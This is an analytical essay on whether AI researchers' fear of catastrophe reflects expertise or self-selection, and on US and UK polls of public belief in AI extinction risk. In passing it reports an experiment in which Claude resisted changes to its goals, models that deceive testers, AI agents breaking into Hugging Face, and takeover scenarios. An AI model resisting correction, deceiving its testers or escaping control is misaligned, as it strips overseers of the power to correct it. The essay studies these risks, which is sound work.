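Some insiders have commented on how widespread the worry is. Anna Wang, who has worked at DeepMind and Anthropic, called Coxon's view common among her peers, but people who work closely together often share opinions that are less common elsewhere. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which fits poorly with his claim that "the people building AI" earnestly believe it could kill everyone.

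Samuel Marks, one of Hubinger's colleagues, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If this is true, it supports the claim that better-informed researchers worry more, since senior staff usually know more about a company's plans. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a more safety-minded company, so its most senior people may have been worried before they learned any of its secrets. The AI Impacts survey, which covered AI researchers in general, found slightly less worry among those who had spent longer in their field.

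### Whether executives are more frightened in private

Coxon also claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but wrote that "I hear the same people express fear privately". Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* gives the passage in full. His claim reverses the usual suspicion that the companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful.

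The claim has some support, most of it indirect. Turner agreed that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone, and Marks's remark suggests that managers at Anthropic are more afraid than their staff. The best independent evidence comes from the journalist Jasmine Sun, who goes to Silicon Valley's parties and conferences and interviews AI researchers off the record. Qureshi, introducing a podcast interview with her, says that some of the researchers think there is a chance their technology will kill everyone. None of this evidence compares an executive's private statements with the same person's public ones, and Coxon's thread doesn't name anyone.

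Executives have also said alarming things in public. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement in 2023. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has put it at around 20%. TimesLIVE's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) reports that Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman all warned, the weekend after Coxon resigned, that AI might soon improve itself and escape human control. Executives therefore don't hide the danger altogether, though Coxon could still be right that they sound calmer in public than they feel.

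An anonymous survey would better show what laboratory staff believe, because they would have less reason to soften their answers than in an interview. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, has invited employees of six leading developers to take one and plans to publish a report. But since any employee can take part, the most worried might again be the most likely to answer.

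## Whether a link between knowledge and worry shows that the worry is justified

Researchers who know the AI safety literature seem to be slightly more worried than those who don't. Even if a perfect survey found a much stronger link, it wouldn't follow that AI is dangerous, because at least four different processes could produce it:

- studying AI safety makes people worry
- people who already worry choose to study AI safety
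- a third trait, such as a taste for abstract argument, leads people both to study the subject and to worry
- people pick up both the reading and the worry from friends, teachers and colleagues

If studying the material causes the worry and the material is sound, outsiders have some reason to worry too. The link could also support the worry if good judgment leads people both to study the material and to worry. Otherwise the link is weak evidence about AI.

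### A correlation without any learning

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 AI researchers are worried about catastrophe. Half of the worried researchers then read the safety literature, as do 5% of the other 800, and nobody changes their mind. Of the 140 readers, 100 (71%) are worried, compared with 100 (12%) of the 860 non-readers. In a survey, readers would be about six times as likely as non-readers to be worried, even though the reading had no effect on anyone.

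The correlation between reading and worry in this example is 0.52, more than twice as strong as the one Field found. Much milder selection would be enough to match his result. If only a fifth of the worried researchers read the literature, the correlation is 0.22.

In a second hypothetical case, a lottery decides which 140 people read the literature. Beforehand, 16 of them are worried, about the same share as among everyone else, and the reading persuades 84 more. Afterwards, 100 of the 140 readers and 100 of the 860 non-readers are worried, as in the first case, so a single survey taken then can't show which case occurred.

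If worried people choose to read more, the survey would find a link between knowledge and worry even if AI were harmless. The worry could still be justified, since the original 200 may have had excellent reasons for it. The link supports the worry more directly if the reading persuades people, but only as much as the arguments that persuaded them do.

### Temperament and company

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes two approaches to AI risk in *More Is Different for AI* (2022). The difference between them could be a third trait of this kind. In the passages that Field quotes, people who take the engineering approach start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious, or minor but likely to get worse. People who take the philosophy approach start from the limiting case of very advanced systems and take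 thought experiments seriously even when they would be implausible with today's technology.

A researcher with a philosophical temperament will probably find essays on superintelligence worth reading and their conclusions believable. One with an engineering temperament may find them neither worth reading nor believable. The first will then know more and worry more than the second, even if the essays didn't change how worried either of them was.

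Steinhardt reports that committed engineers tend to see the philosophers as confused and ungrounded, while committed philosophers see most engineering work as irrelevant at best to long-term safety. He put the typical machine-learning researcher's sympathy for the philosophy approach at about 0%. He himself started out mostly on the engineering side and moved towards the middle. In the comments on a later post, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, he wrote that the field by default relies on 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy for predictions, and that he would prefer closer to half and half.

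He was answering a reader who had noticed that all his evidence for sudden changes in AI systems came from engineering, and who asked whether the philosophy approach had ever predicted anything better. The same question is fair to ask about the worried researchers. The fact that a philosophical temperament makes people worry counts in favour of the worry if the temperament helps them foresee new dangers, and against it if it mainly makes them too ready to believe long arguments.

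The people around someone can have a similar effect. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, repeats the philosopher G. A. Cohen's observation that most Oxford graduate students of his generation accepted the distinction between statements that are true by definition and statements that are true because of how the world is, while most Harvard students rejected it. The two groups were presumably equally clever and had access to the same books. The gap between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and OpenAI in the 2021 survey looks rather like this, although people also choose employers who already agree with them.

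Philosophers disagree about whether someone who discovers such an influence should become less confident. Some compare the influence to a pill that changes your beliefs at random. Others think people can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence. De Cruz thinks some influences are harmless and others aren't. In her example, a voter who learns that a political campaign has been sending her fake news chosen to suit her anxieties would do well to check her sources again. By the same standard, researchers whose friends or colleagues have all shared their view have a reason to re-examine the arguments, whether they are worried or calm.

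### Climate science or philosophy of religion

Climate scientists are more convinced than other scientists that people are warming the planet. In a survey of earth scientists that Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman published in 2009, 82% thought human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Among the climate specialists who published mainly on climate change, 75 out of 77, or 97%, thought so. Few people would attribute this difference to alarmists choosing to become climatologists.

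In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) compares doubts about AI risk to climate denial and thinks AI may leave less room for error. He writes that the climate warms by a few degrees in a century, whereas a sudden leap to superintelligence would be like a rise of 100 degrees in a week.

Philosophy of religion is a less flattering comparison. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, about 73% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards atheism, but about 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism. The specialists may know better arguments, but people who believe in God also have more reason to spend a career on arguments about God. According to the blog post *Quick Links* (2012), when philosophers discussed whether to defer to these specialists, the main reply was that self-selection, motivated reasoning and confirmation bias probably explained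 the pattern.

*Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* argues that philosophers of religion are the relevant experts, if anyone is, and that selection has also shaped the views of philosophers in general. Selection may have shaped AI researchers' views in the same way. Someone who thinks that AI might end humanity has a good reason not to build it, so machine learning may have lost some of its most worried people before anyone surveyed them.

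Outsiders can trust climate specialists largely because other people can check their evidence. Thermometers and satellites record the warming, and physicists understand why carbon dioxide traps heat. AI safety has some evidence of this kind. Instrumental convergence implies that a system will resist changes to its goals, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude did so. But that experiment doesn't show that an AI would kill everyone, and Growiec and Prettner write that such an event has no historical precedents or even close analogies.

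Yampolskiy concedes much of this. He calls it denial to reject the dangers of existing AI, but accepts that doubt about superintelligence can reasonably be called scepticism, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test systems that don't exist. Steinhardt uses the climate comparison more cautiously in Imbue's *Episode 12 Jacob Steinhardt UC Berkeley*, a podcast interview. He says regular heat waves and fires eventually made climate change hard to doubt, but people would have wanted to act before that. Subtler measurements helped them act earlier, and also prepared them to see the extreme weather as a convincing sign. On this view, AI safety researchers should look for the equivalent of small changes in temperature.

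It also matters whether the belief or the career came first. The first climate scientists can't have joined the field because they feared global warming, since hardly anyone did yet. Many AI safety researchers joined because they were already afraid, though Hinton and Bengio did not.

In *Diagnosing Bias in Philosophy of Religion* (2013), Draper and Nichols suggest another test, which is whether people admit evidence against their own view. A philosopher who believes in God could consistently admit that terrible suffering is strong evidence against God's existence but say that stronger evidence outweighs it. Yet philosophers of religion almost never make such admissions, which suggests that many are arguing for a side. Worried AI researchers do somewhat better on this test. Alex Turner and Evan Hubinger, for example, both included reassuring points in their warnings.

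So the better comparison depends on the claim. Specialists who report that current models deceive their testers or resist retraining are much like climate scientists with new measurements, and outsiders have good reason to listen. When the same specialists give a probability of extinction, they are more like philosophers of religion, because they are weighing long arguments that no measurement has yet settled.

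### When expert intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about expert intuition, but in a 2009 paper they agreed on when to trust it. The environment has to be regular enough for some signs to predict what happens next, and the expert needs long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players and experienced firefighters meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't, however confident they feel.

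Machine-learning researchers try a method, measure the error rate and often find out within days whether it worked, so their hunches about what will train well deserve trust. But this experience gives them no practice at judging what a system smarter than all of them would do.

Safety researchers get feedback on some of their predictions. For example, they can test whether a model will deceive its testers. They get no feedback on their predictions about superintelligence, and many of them see that as the problem. Growiec and Prettner write that people must solve the alignment problem on the first critical try, because no one will be able to switch off or reprogram a system that has taken control. If they are right, the lack of feedback is a reason to worry, but also a reason to distrust anyone's intuition about how much.

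Forecasters get the best feedback, but only on short-term questions, and in the 2022 tournament their accuracy on those questions had almost no relation to their estimates of long-run risk. So none of the three kinds of expertise comes with practice at estimating the chance of extinction. Outsiders deciding how seriously to take someone's p(doom) have to look at the argument behind it.

Growiec and Prettner show what such an argument might look like when they break p(doom) into four probabilities:

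- *p*₁, that someone builds AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people
- *p*₂, that this AI takes over the important decisions, if someone builds it
- *p*₃, that its goals then conflict with human flourishing
- *p*₄, that an AI whose goals start out good can't correct them when they later turn out to be flawed

Disaster can come from bad goals at the start or from good goals that later go wrong, so p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄. Someone who knows nothing about these steps might put each at 50%, which gives 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19%.

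That is close to 18%, the average answer in the latest AI Impacts survey. The match is probably a coincidence and doesn't show that the researchers were guessing, but it does show that someone with no relevant knowledge can arrive at a p(doom) of this size. Another person could reach the same figure while disagreeing with the first about nearly everything, because they are certain that such AI is coming, think a takeover fairly unlikely and expect the AI's goals to be mostly good.

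### Whether people who build AI are the right experts

Under the heading "Wrong Experts", Yampolskiy argues that the calm of many machine-learning researchers shouldn't reassure anyone if building AI doesn't teach people to judge its dangers. He writes that someone who knows everything about cement isn't necessarily an expert on where to put emergency exits, although both are important in constructing a building. AI researchers mostly specialise in a narrow area such as computer vision, and many of those who comment on AI risk seem not to have read the main books on it. He thinks others have seen only weak versions of the argument for AI risk, or have found a flaw in one account of how disaster could happen and concluded that it couldn't happen any other way.

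The cement comparison is a good reason not to treat skill at building AI as enough, but it doesn't show that safety researchers have the missing skill. The people who decide where emergency exits go have learned from buildings that burned down, but no superintelligence has escaped, so safety researchers have no comparable cases to learn from.

In 2021 Yampolskiy complained that people were taking the opinions of web developers and psychologists on AI safety seriously, and wrote that a lack of formal training should count heavily against them. But on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) he said that people who are not experts "seem to have a lot more common sense about this", while experts tend to promise a solution if someone gives them more grant money, more time and a smarter team. He may be right about both groups. But someone who trusts experts over the public only when the experts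 are worried is relying on his own view of the risk.

Some sceptics know the arguments well. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues wrote *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* in response to the 2023 extinction statement. All four work in AI research, one of them at Google. They accept that a superintelligence could in principle wipe out humanity but consider it extremely unlikely.

Worried people often point out that intelligent species have driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Richards and colleagues reply that intelligence doesn't decide such cases. More than 350 million years ago, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped kill off three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. One species usually wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment. AI currently does none of these, and it depends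 on people for its electricity, chips and cables. A superintelligence would therefore have reason to keep us alive, at least until machines could run every mine, factory and power plant without us. Reaching that point would take a long time, and people could intervene at each step.

The plants are an awkward example for the sceptics, because they show that something can cause a mass extinction without being clever or hostile. The point about dependence is stronger, but whether it is reassuring depends on what people do as machines take over each part of the economy. Growiec and Prettner expect competition to push companies into handing decisions to AI, because a company that waits for slow human managers will lose to one that doesn't. People could then see every warning sign and carry on anyway. This is a disagreement about economics and politics, and reading more about AI alignment is unlikely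 to resolve it.

Richards and colleagues also compare the case for making extinction a global priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because even a minuscule chance of an infinitely bad hell outweighs everything else. They argue that governments have limited time and attention and shouldn't use this reasoning to decide how to spend them. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which might reduce the risk of a rogue AI but make it harder to keep the industry transparent and prevent monopolies.

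This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the risk is tiny and wants to act on it only because the stakes are infinite. Most worried researchers don't think it is tiny, and a 10% chance of disaster justifies precautions even if the stakes are finite. Growiec and Prettner use a model that gives less weight to well-being in the distant future, so it doesn't treat extinction as infinitely bad. They conclude that even a low probability would justify spending heavily on safety. The comparison with Pascal works only if the sceptics have already shown that the probability is very low.

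### Who gains from alarm and who gains from calm

AI developers have an interest in believing that AI is safe. Yampolskiy lists their careers, funding, reputations and stock options, and adds that they fear any concession could lead to costly rules or a ban. He compares them to the tobacco companies that assured the public for years that cigarettes were harmless. As an example of the pressure, he reports that a paper on deliberately malicious AI prompted some senior researchers to contact its authors because they were concerned about how it might affect AI funding.

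The tobacco comparison doesn't fit the heads of AI companies very well, since they announce the danger themselves while continuing to develop AI. The companies may be using the warnings to seek favourable rules, as Gebru and LeCun suspect, and also as marketing. Saying that a product could end the world implies that it is very powerful, which appeals to investors and customers. Alternatively, each executive may sincerely believe that the danger is real and that competitors would build the technology anyway. Executives would make the same public statements in either case, so we can't tell from the statements alone which explanation is true.

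Marketing is a much worse explanation for what other researchers believe. A large majority of participants in Field's survey agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Most participants were academics, and Field collected no personal information, so few of them can have been trying to promote an AI product.

People who warn about AI have interests too. Journalists quote them, conferences invite them, and some of them work for organisations whose donors would leave if the danger went away. Yampolskiy's remark about grant money suggests that funders may favour a particular degree of worry. They have little reason to pay for research on a problem that barely exists or one that nobody can solve. A safety researcher who wants a grant therefore has an incentive to believe that the danger is serious but that good research could reduce it, though this belief may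 well be true.

Self-esteem can also bias people's views of the risk in either direction. Yampolskiy quotes a suggestion that some people reject the idea of superintelligence because they don't want to think a machine could replace them. But it can be just as flattering to believe that your own research might save the world.

These interests are reasons to check what people say and to look for witnesses who have little to gain, but they don't show who is right. Epidemiologists refuted the tobacco companies with data on lung cancer, and would have been right no matter who was paying them.

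### How to tell the explanations apart

A study that followed machine-learning students from before they read anything about AI safety could show whether knowledge or worry comes first, which a single survey can't. Every year the organisers would test what the students know, instead of asking them to rate themselves, and record how worried they are. They could also pay a random half of the students to take a term-long course with a reading list that includes the best sceptics as well as worried writers.

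| Explanation | What the yearly surveys would find | What the course would do |
|---|---|---|
| Study causes worry | Future readers start out no more worried than others, and become more worried after reading | Raise worry |
| Worry causes study | Future readers are already more worried before they read | Little or nothing |
| A third trait causes both | Readers and non-readers with the same temperament are equally worried | Little or nothing |
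| Social circles spread both | Reading and worry both rise after someone joins a worried group | Little, if students read alone |

The study would need about 330 people in each group, roughly 15 times as many as Field had, to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the share of worried students from 12% to 20%. The long debate in the 2023 adversarial collaboration hardly changed the sceptics' views, which suggests that studying the risk is not a strong cause of worry, at least in people who had already dismissed it.

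An easier method is to ask people how they came to their views. De Cruz asked philosophers of religion why they had specialised in the subject and whether their religious beliefs had changed since they became philosophers. She concluded that upbringing and other factors with no bearing on the truth definitely influence their views. She warned that such a survey probably understates these influences, because people don't notice all of them and like to appear rational. AI safety researchers could answer the same questions, but the survey would have the same drawback.

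A study over time should also ask about each step of the argument separately. As far as Growiec and Prettner know, nobody has asked experts for the four probabilities in their formula. Suppose students who read about instrumental convergence raised their estimates of the chance of a takeover but not of how soon anyone will build a powerful AI. They would probably be responding to the argument, which is about what a powerful AI would do, not when it will arrive. If all their estimates rose together, they might just be absorbing the mood of the people who recommended the reading.

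## What opinion polls show about the public

In October 2025, the polling company YouGov asked 1,770 American adults, on behalf of Yahoo News, how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely. If the public stayed quiet because it didn't know that AI might be deadly, few people should have given that answer. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post about why so few of these people act on their belief, reports that 85% of chatbot users in the same survey found chatbots at least somewhat helpful.

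### Belief

Later polls differ on how widespread this belief is. The 2025 figure in the table comes from SmarterArticles, and the rest come from The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

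| Poll of Americans | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 (voters only) | Whether humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Public First for POLITICO, September 2026 | The risk that AI will one day destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
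| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post, October 2026 | The risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high |

Much of the disagreement between polls probably comes from their wording. News outlets reported the POLITICO poll as finding that 63% of Americans think AI could destroy humanity, but that figure includes the 26% who see a "moderate" risk. Someone who puts the chance at 5% might reasonably call it moderate. Without that 26%, the share is 37%, close to the 33% in the Ipsos poll who called the risk high.

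The gap between 53% and 27% is harder to explain, since both questions were about what was likely. Belief is very unlikely to have halved in eight months when Americans were becoming more negative about AI. The Argument asked about extinction, while the phrase "destroy humanity" in the other poll may have made some people think of a ruined society with survivors.

These differences also undermine SmarterArticles' claim that belief rose after Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger's warnings in September 2026. It may have risen, but we can't tell by comparing the POLITICO and Yahoo polls, because seeing a moderate risk is different from thinking disaster is likely.

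Poll results also depend on whether the question sets a deadline. In spring 2023, 44% of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, when asked without a deadline. A few weeks later Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults about the risk within specific periods. It estimated that 22% of the public thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within fifty years, and 9% within ten. The two surveys offered slightly different answer options, which may explain some of the drop. But many people who say that AI could end humanity evidently don't expect it soon.

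Even the way a poll describes AI can change the result. In January 2023, Monmouth University described it as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that only 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities put that figure at 48%. Rethink Priorities suspected that Monmouth's phrase had made people imagine hostile machines, but its own poll had also offered more answers to choose from.

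The best way to find a trend is to repeat the same question, but Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable polling on AI is rare. In 2023, YouGov found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. In September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Three years of news about AI raised concern among liberals but not among conservatives, who may have seen less of that news or trusted it less, especially once President Trump began calling the warnings a hoax.

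### Worry

Rethink Priorities estimated in 2023 that 72% of Americans worried little or not at all day to day about AI's negative effects on their own lives and society, 21% worried a fair amount, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. Yet YouGov had found shortly before that 46% were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race.

Rethink Priorities explains the difference by noting that "concerned" has several meanings. People may be reporting how likely they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Someone who last thought about AI a month ago can truthfully say that they are "very concerned", because the end of humanity would be terrible, and that they hardly ever worry about it.

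In a roughly comparable recent poll, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans in the spring to pick the words that described their feelings about advances in AI. 54% chose "cautious" and 47% "concerned", but only 23% chose "scared" and 14% "overwhelmed". Americans have almost certainly become more worried since 2023, though. SmarterArticles reports that in Pew Research Center surveys, the share who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in mid-2026. In late September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

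People can agree that AI threatens humanity and still feel calm if they expect the harm to happen to society and not to them. In YouGov's spring survey, 61% thought AI would affect society a lot, but only 19% thought it would affect their own life a lot. In the Ipsos poll, 57% called AI bad for society, while half said it was good for them personally.

The prospect of extinction also seems to cause less everyday worry than the prospect of ordinary harm. When Rethink Priorities compared people's answers in 2023, worry was more strongly linked to expecting AI to do more harm than good than to believing in extinction within fifty years. Rethink Priorities suggests that people find it easier to imagine losing a job, and that they may dwell on it more because they can prepare for it.

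*Според повечето американци изкуственият интелект се развива твърде бързо*, a Bulgarian report on an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, describes a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota whose biggest fear is that AI will take jobs, including his own. He can already picture convoys of driverless trucks on the interstate. He also brings up *The Terminator*, in which machines kill most of humanity, but says he doesn't know how far things will go and has no control over them.

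### Salience

Few people think of AI when asked an open question about what could end humanity. In summer 2024 Rethink Priorities asked roughly 1,450 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. It estimated that 9% of the public would name AI. Far more would name climate change (58%), nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%) or cosmic events such as asteroid strikes (25%). The Existential Risk Observatory had found similar figures for AI, about 7% in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands.

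When YouGov asked Britons in 2023 to choose up to three threats from a list, about 17% chose AI. That is nearly twice the share who named AI unprompted in Rethink Priorities' survey, even though YouGov's respondents typically chose only two threats and Rethink Priorities' nearly always gave three. Some people probably find the threat believable but don't think of it on their own, while others may think of it but fear looking silly until a pollster lists it.

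The share of people choosing AI was also rising. New Humanist reports that only 7% of Britons had chosen it from YouGov's list in 2022. All these figures predate the warnings of 2026, so the share who would name AI unprompted today could be considerably higher.

The Argument measured both belief and salience in the same 3,008 voters. While 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The Argument reports that 25% held the belief without ranking the issue. It follows that only about 2% of voters did both, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. (Because of rounding, the true share could be anything from 1% to 3%.)

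It also follows that most of the 6% of voters who ranked AI highly, about 4% of all voters, did not think extinction likely. They presumably had other reasons, such as jobs. So believing that extinction is likely seems to do little to make AI a political priority, and people can make it a priority without that belief.

The Argument's headline that the 25% "don't care" is too harsh, because voters could name only two issues. Someone who puts AI third, after the cost of living and healthcare, may care about it a good deal. In other polling reported by Gizmodo, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues for American voters in 2026 but had gained more in importance than any other.

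SmarterArticles also cites a Gallup survey from March 2026, in which 61% of Americans said they worried a great deal about healthcare and AI didn't appear. This is weak evidence of how worried people are about AI, because Gallup chose the sixteen subjects it asked about and AI wasn't one of them.

### Readiness to act

Most polls ask which policies people support but nothing closer to action, and the answers suggest strong public support for controls on AI. Quinnipiac found that 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the Associated Press-NORC poll, about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

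Support for a halt depends heavily on the alternatives a poll offers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause until developers could prove their systems safe. In the POLITICO poll, 48% preferred a pause and 31% preferred to continue. But when Quinnipiac offered four options two weeks later, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who prefer a pause to continuing would apparently accept a slowdown instead.

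A person can support any of these policies without spending time on them, and politicians can ignore such support if they don't expect to lose votes over it. New Humanist reports that four in five Americans backed a 2024 Californian bill to regulate the largest AI developers, but the bill failed after intense lobbying by the industry.

Polls of this size couldn't measure readiness to protest well even if they asked about it. If one in every thousand Americans who favour a pause would join a march, that would be roughly 130,000 people, enough for a very large demonstration, but POLITICO's sample of 2,064 would contain only about one of them. Many more people would probably tell a pollster they would march than would turn up, because saying yes is easier than going.

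### Whether the public worries less than researchers

The polls don't support the knowledge-deficit explanation's assumption that the public is less worried about catastrophe than the experts are. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, the median American put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 15%. The median researcher gave 5% for the next hundred years in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and 10% with no deadline in the December 2024 survey. The public's estimate was higher even though it covered only extinction, while both researcher figures also included permanent disempowerment.

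Answers behind the public's 15% figure varied widely, and the most common was only about 1%. People who have never estimated such a probability may also choose a number almost at random. But these results don't suggest that the public is calm and needs experts to alarm it.

Americans also seem gloomier than researchers about AI in general. Most researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey expected high-level machine intelligence to turn out well, whereas most Americans in the 2026 Ipsos poll called AI bad for society. The contrast is large, although the surveys asked different questions in different years and the researchers were judging a future technology.

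On the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, members of the public thought a smaller AI disaster, one causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, was much less likely than experts did. Ordinary people may have a general sense that AI is dangerous and give fairly similar answers whether a pollster asks about fifty deaths or eight billion. Experts are more likely to treat these as separate forecasts.

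The public may not realize how fast AI is improving. In its spring survey, YouGov asked people to compare AI with professionals at a random selection of 22 tasks, both now and in ten years' time. For creating software, 34% thought AI was better now and 37% thought it would be better in ten years. The share rose from 26% to 28% for scientific research and fell from 47% to 45% for translation. People expected larger gains in a few areas, such as medical diagnosis (22% to 31%), but overall they seemed to think that AI in 2036 would be much like AI today. In the December 2024 AI Impacts survey, by contrast, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042.

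Yet most Americans also think AI is developing too fast. In June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents said so, although 43% of Americans thought AI reasons worse than humans do and only 21% thought it reasons about equally well. People can dislike how fast a technology is developing without having thought about where it will be in ten years.

### Whether people who know more about AI worry more

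Polls of the public give some support to the idea that people who know more about AI worry more about it. In 2023 YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a survey from late 2024 in which 36% of all respondents had this concern, as did 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI.

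But the researcher Ognyanova concluded from a survey of 5,154 adults that AI "use appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge" (Rutgers, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 2026). If so, people who claim to know a great deal may mainly be confident. The 2024 survey also had only 1,110 respondents. If a tenth of them claimed that much knowledge, the margin of error on the 49% would be about nine percentage points.

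The 2023 gap may have little to do with AI. People who never used AI tools were also less concerned about some of the other threats on YouGov's list, so they may worry less about the end of the world in general.

Working in technology makes little difference to how concerned people are. When YouGov asked in early 2026 about the danger that "a technology" would end the human race, 43% of people who had ever worked in the industry were concerned, compared with 41% of Americans overall. The technology workers were also more likely to say they were not concerned (51% against 45%), because fewer of them were undecided.

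Other comparisons from 2026 give mixed evidence on whether people more familiar with AI worry more about it. YouGov (2026) found in March that 18% of very liberal Americans used AI regularly, compared with 28% of very conservative ones, although liberals now worry more. Young adults are more familiar with AI than older adults, and in the Ipsos poll 65% of those under 30 called it bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, link young people's growing concern to jobs. But CBS News (2026) found young people somewhat less likely than older ones to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and suggested that familiarity might be the reason. Politics and age clearly affect people's views of AI, and none of these polls separates their effects from the effect of knowledge.

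### Why some people reject the extinction statement

Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the 2023 Statement on AI Risk and 26% disagreed. In a follow-up survey the same year, it asked the 31% who disagreed to explain why. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts their comments into themes, and some people mentioned more than one.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
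|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common objection was about priorities. Many of these people thought it wrong to put AI alongside nuclear war and pandemics, as the statement does, and others considered climate change more urgent. Some of them might still support action on AI, since they only denied that it belongs in the same class. Younger people raised this objection more often than older people (43% versus 28%).

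Some of the other answers seem to reflect gaps in knowledge. Several people wrote that AI can only do what its programmers tell it to, which isn't how developers make modern systems, and one didn't see why anybody couldn't just switch off the computer, a question that the idea of instrumental convergence addresses. But even if every comment about control or lack of capability rested on a mistake, the people who made them would be at most 14% of those who disagreed, or between 4% and 5% of everyone surveyed.

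The "not yet" group is a more promising audience for new information. One person reasoned that the danger must be far off because Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably take down a text message. Someone who judged the threat by the products of 2023 might think differently after reading about the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face. But Rethink Priorities noticed that many people saw no need to worry now simply because AI wasn't dangerous yet. News of AI's progress would change their minds only if it also convinced them that preparations take time.

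## Experiments on which AI risks move people to act

In March 2026 the research organisation Social Change Lab tested 11 arguments about harm from AI on 3,467 British adults. The danger of human extinction did the least to make them willing to act, and damage to the environment did the most. This fits poorly with the knowledge-deficit explanation, which implies that people who learn about the danger will want to act.

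Polls can't test that prediction well, because people who know a lot about AI also differ from others in age, politics and much else. In an experiment, researchers randomly choose who reads about the danger, so the two groups start out alike on average. Suppose 1,000 people read about extinction risk, another 1,000 read about something unrelated, and the researchers then ask everyone to sign a petition. If 30% of the first group and 20% of the second sign, reading about the risk probably added about 100 signatures. If 20% of both groups sign, people weren't held back by a lack of that information.

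Much of the research on AI compares one danger with another, so it doesn't directly measure how much each argument changes people's willingness to act. An argument ranked last out of eleven can still make people more willing to act than before, and the top-ranked argument might have only a small effect.

### The Social Change Lab trial

Social Change Lab pre-registered its trial, recording its plans in advance so that it couldn't later pick the analysis with the most striking result. Participants read about harms such as job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and a superintelligence that wipes out humanity. The lab then measured how willing they were to act and indexed the results. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

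The environmental argument's score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab scored each argument relative to the most effective one. If so, average answers of 4.3 for the best argument and 4.0 for the worst, on a seven-point scale of willingness to act, could produce an index like this one. The 14 for extinction wouldn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act after reading about it, or that the environmental argument was seven times as persuasive.

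Positions in the middle of the ranking are also less certain than those at the ends. If each participant read only one argument, about 315 people read each argument. With groups of that size, a gap of up to seven percentage points in the share who sign a petition could easily be due to chance.

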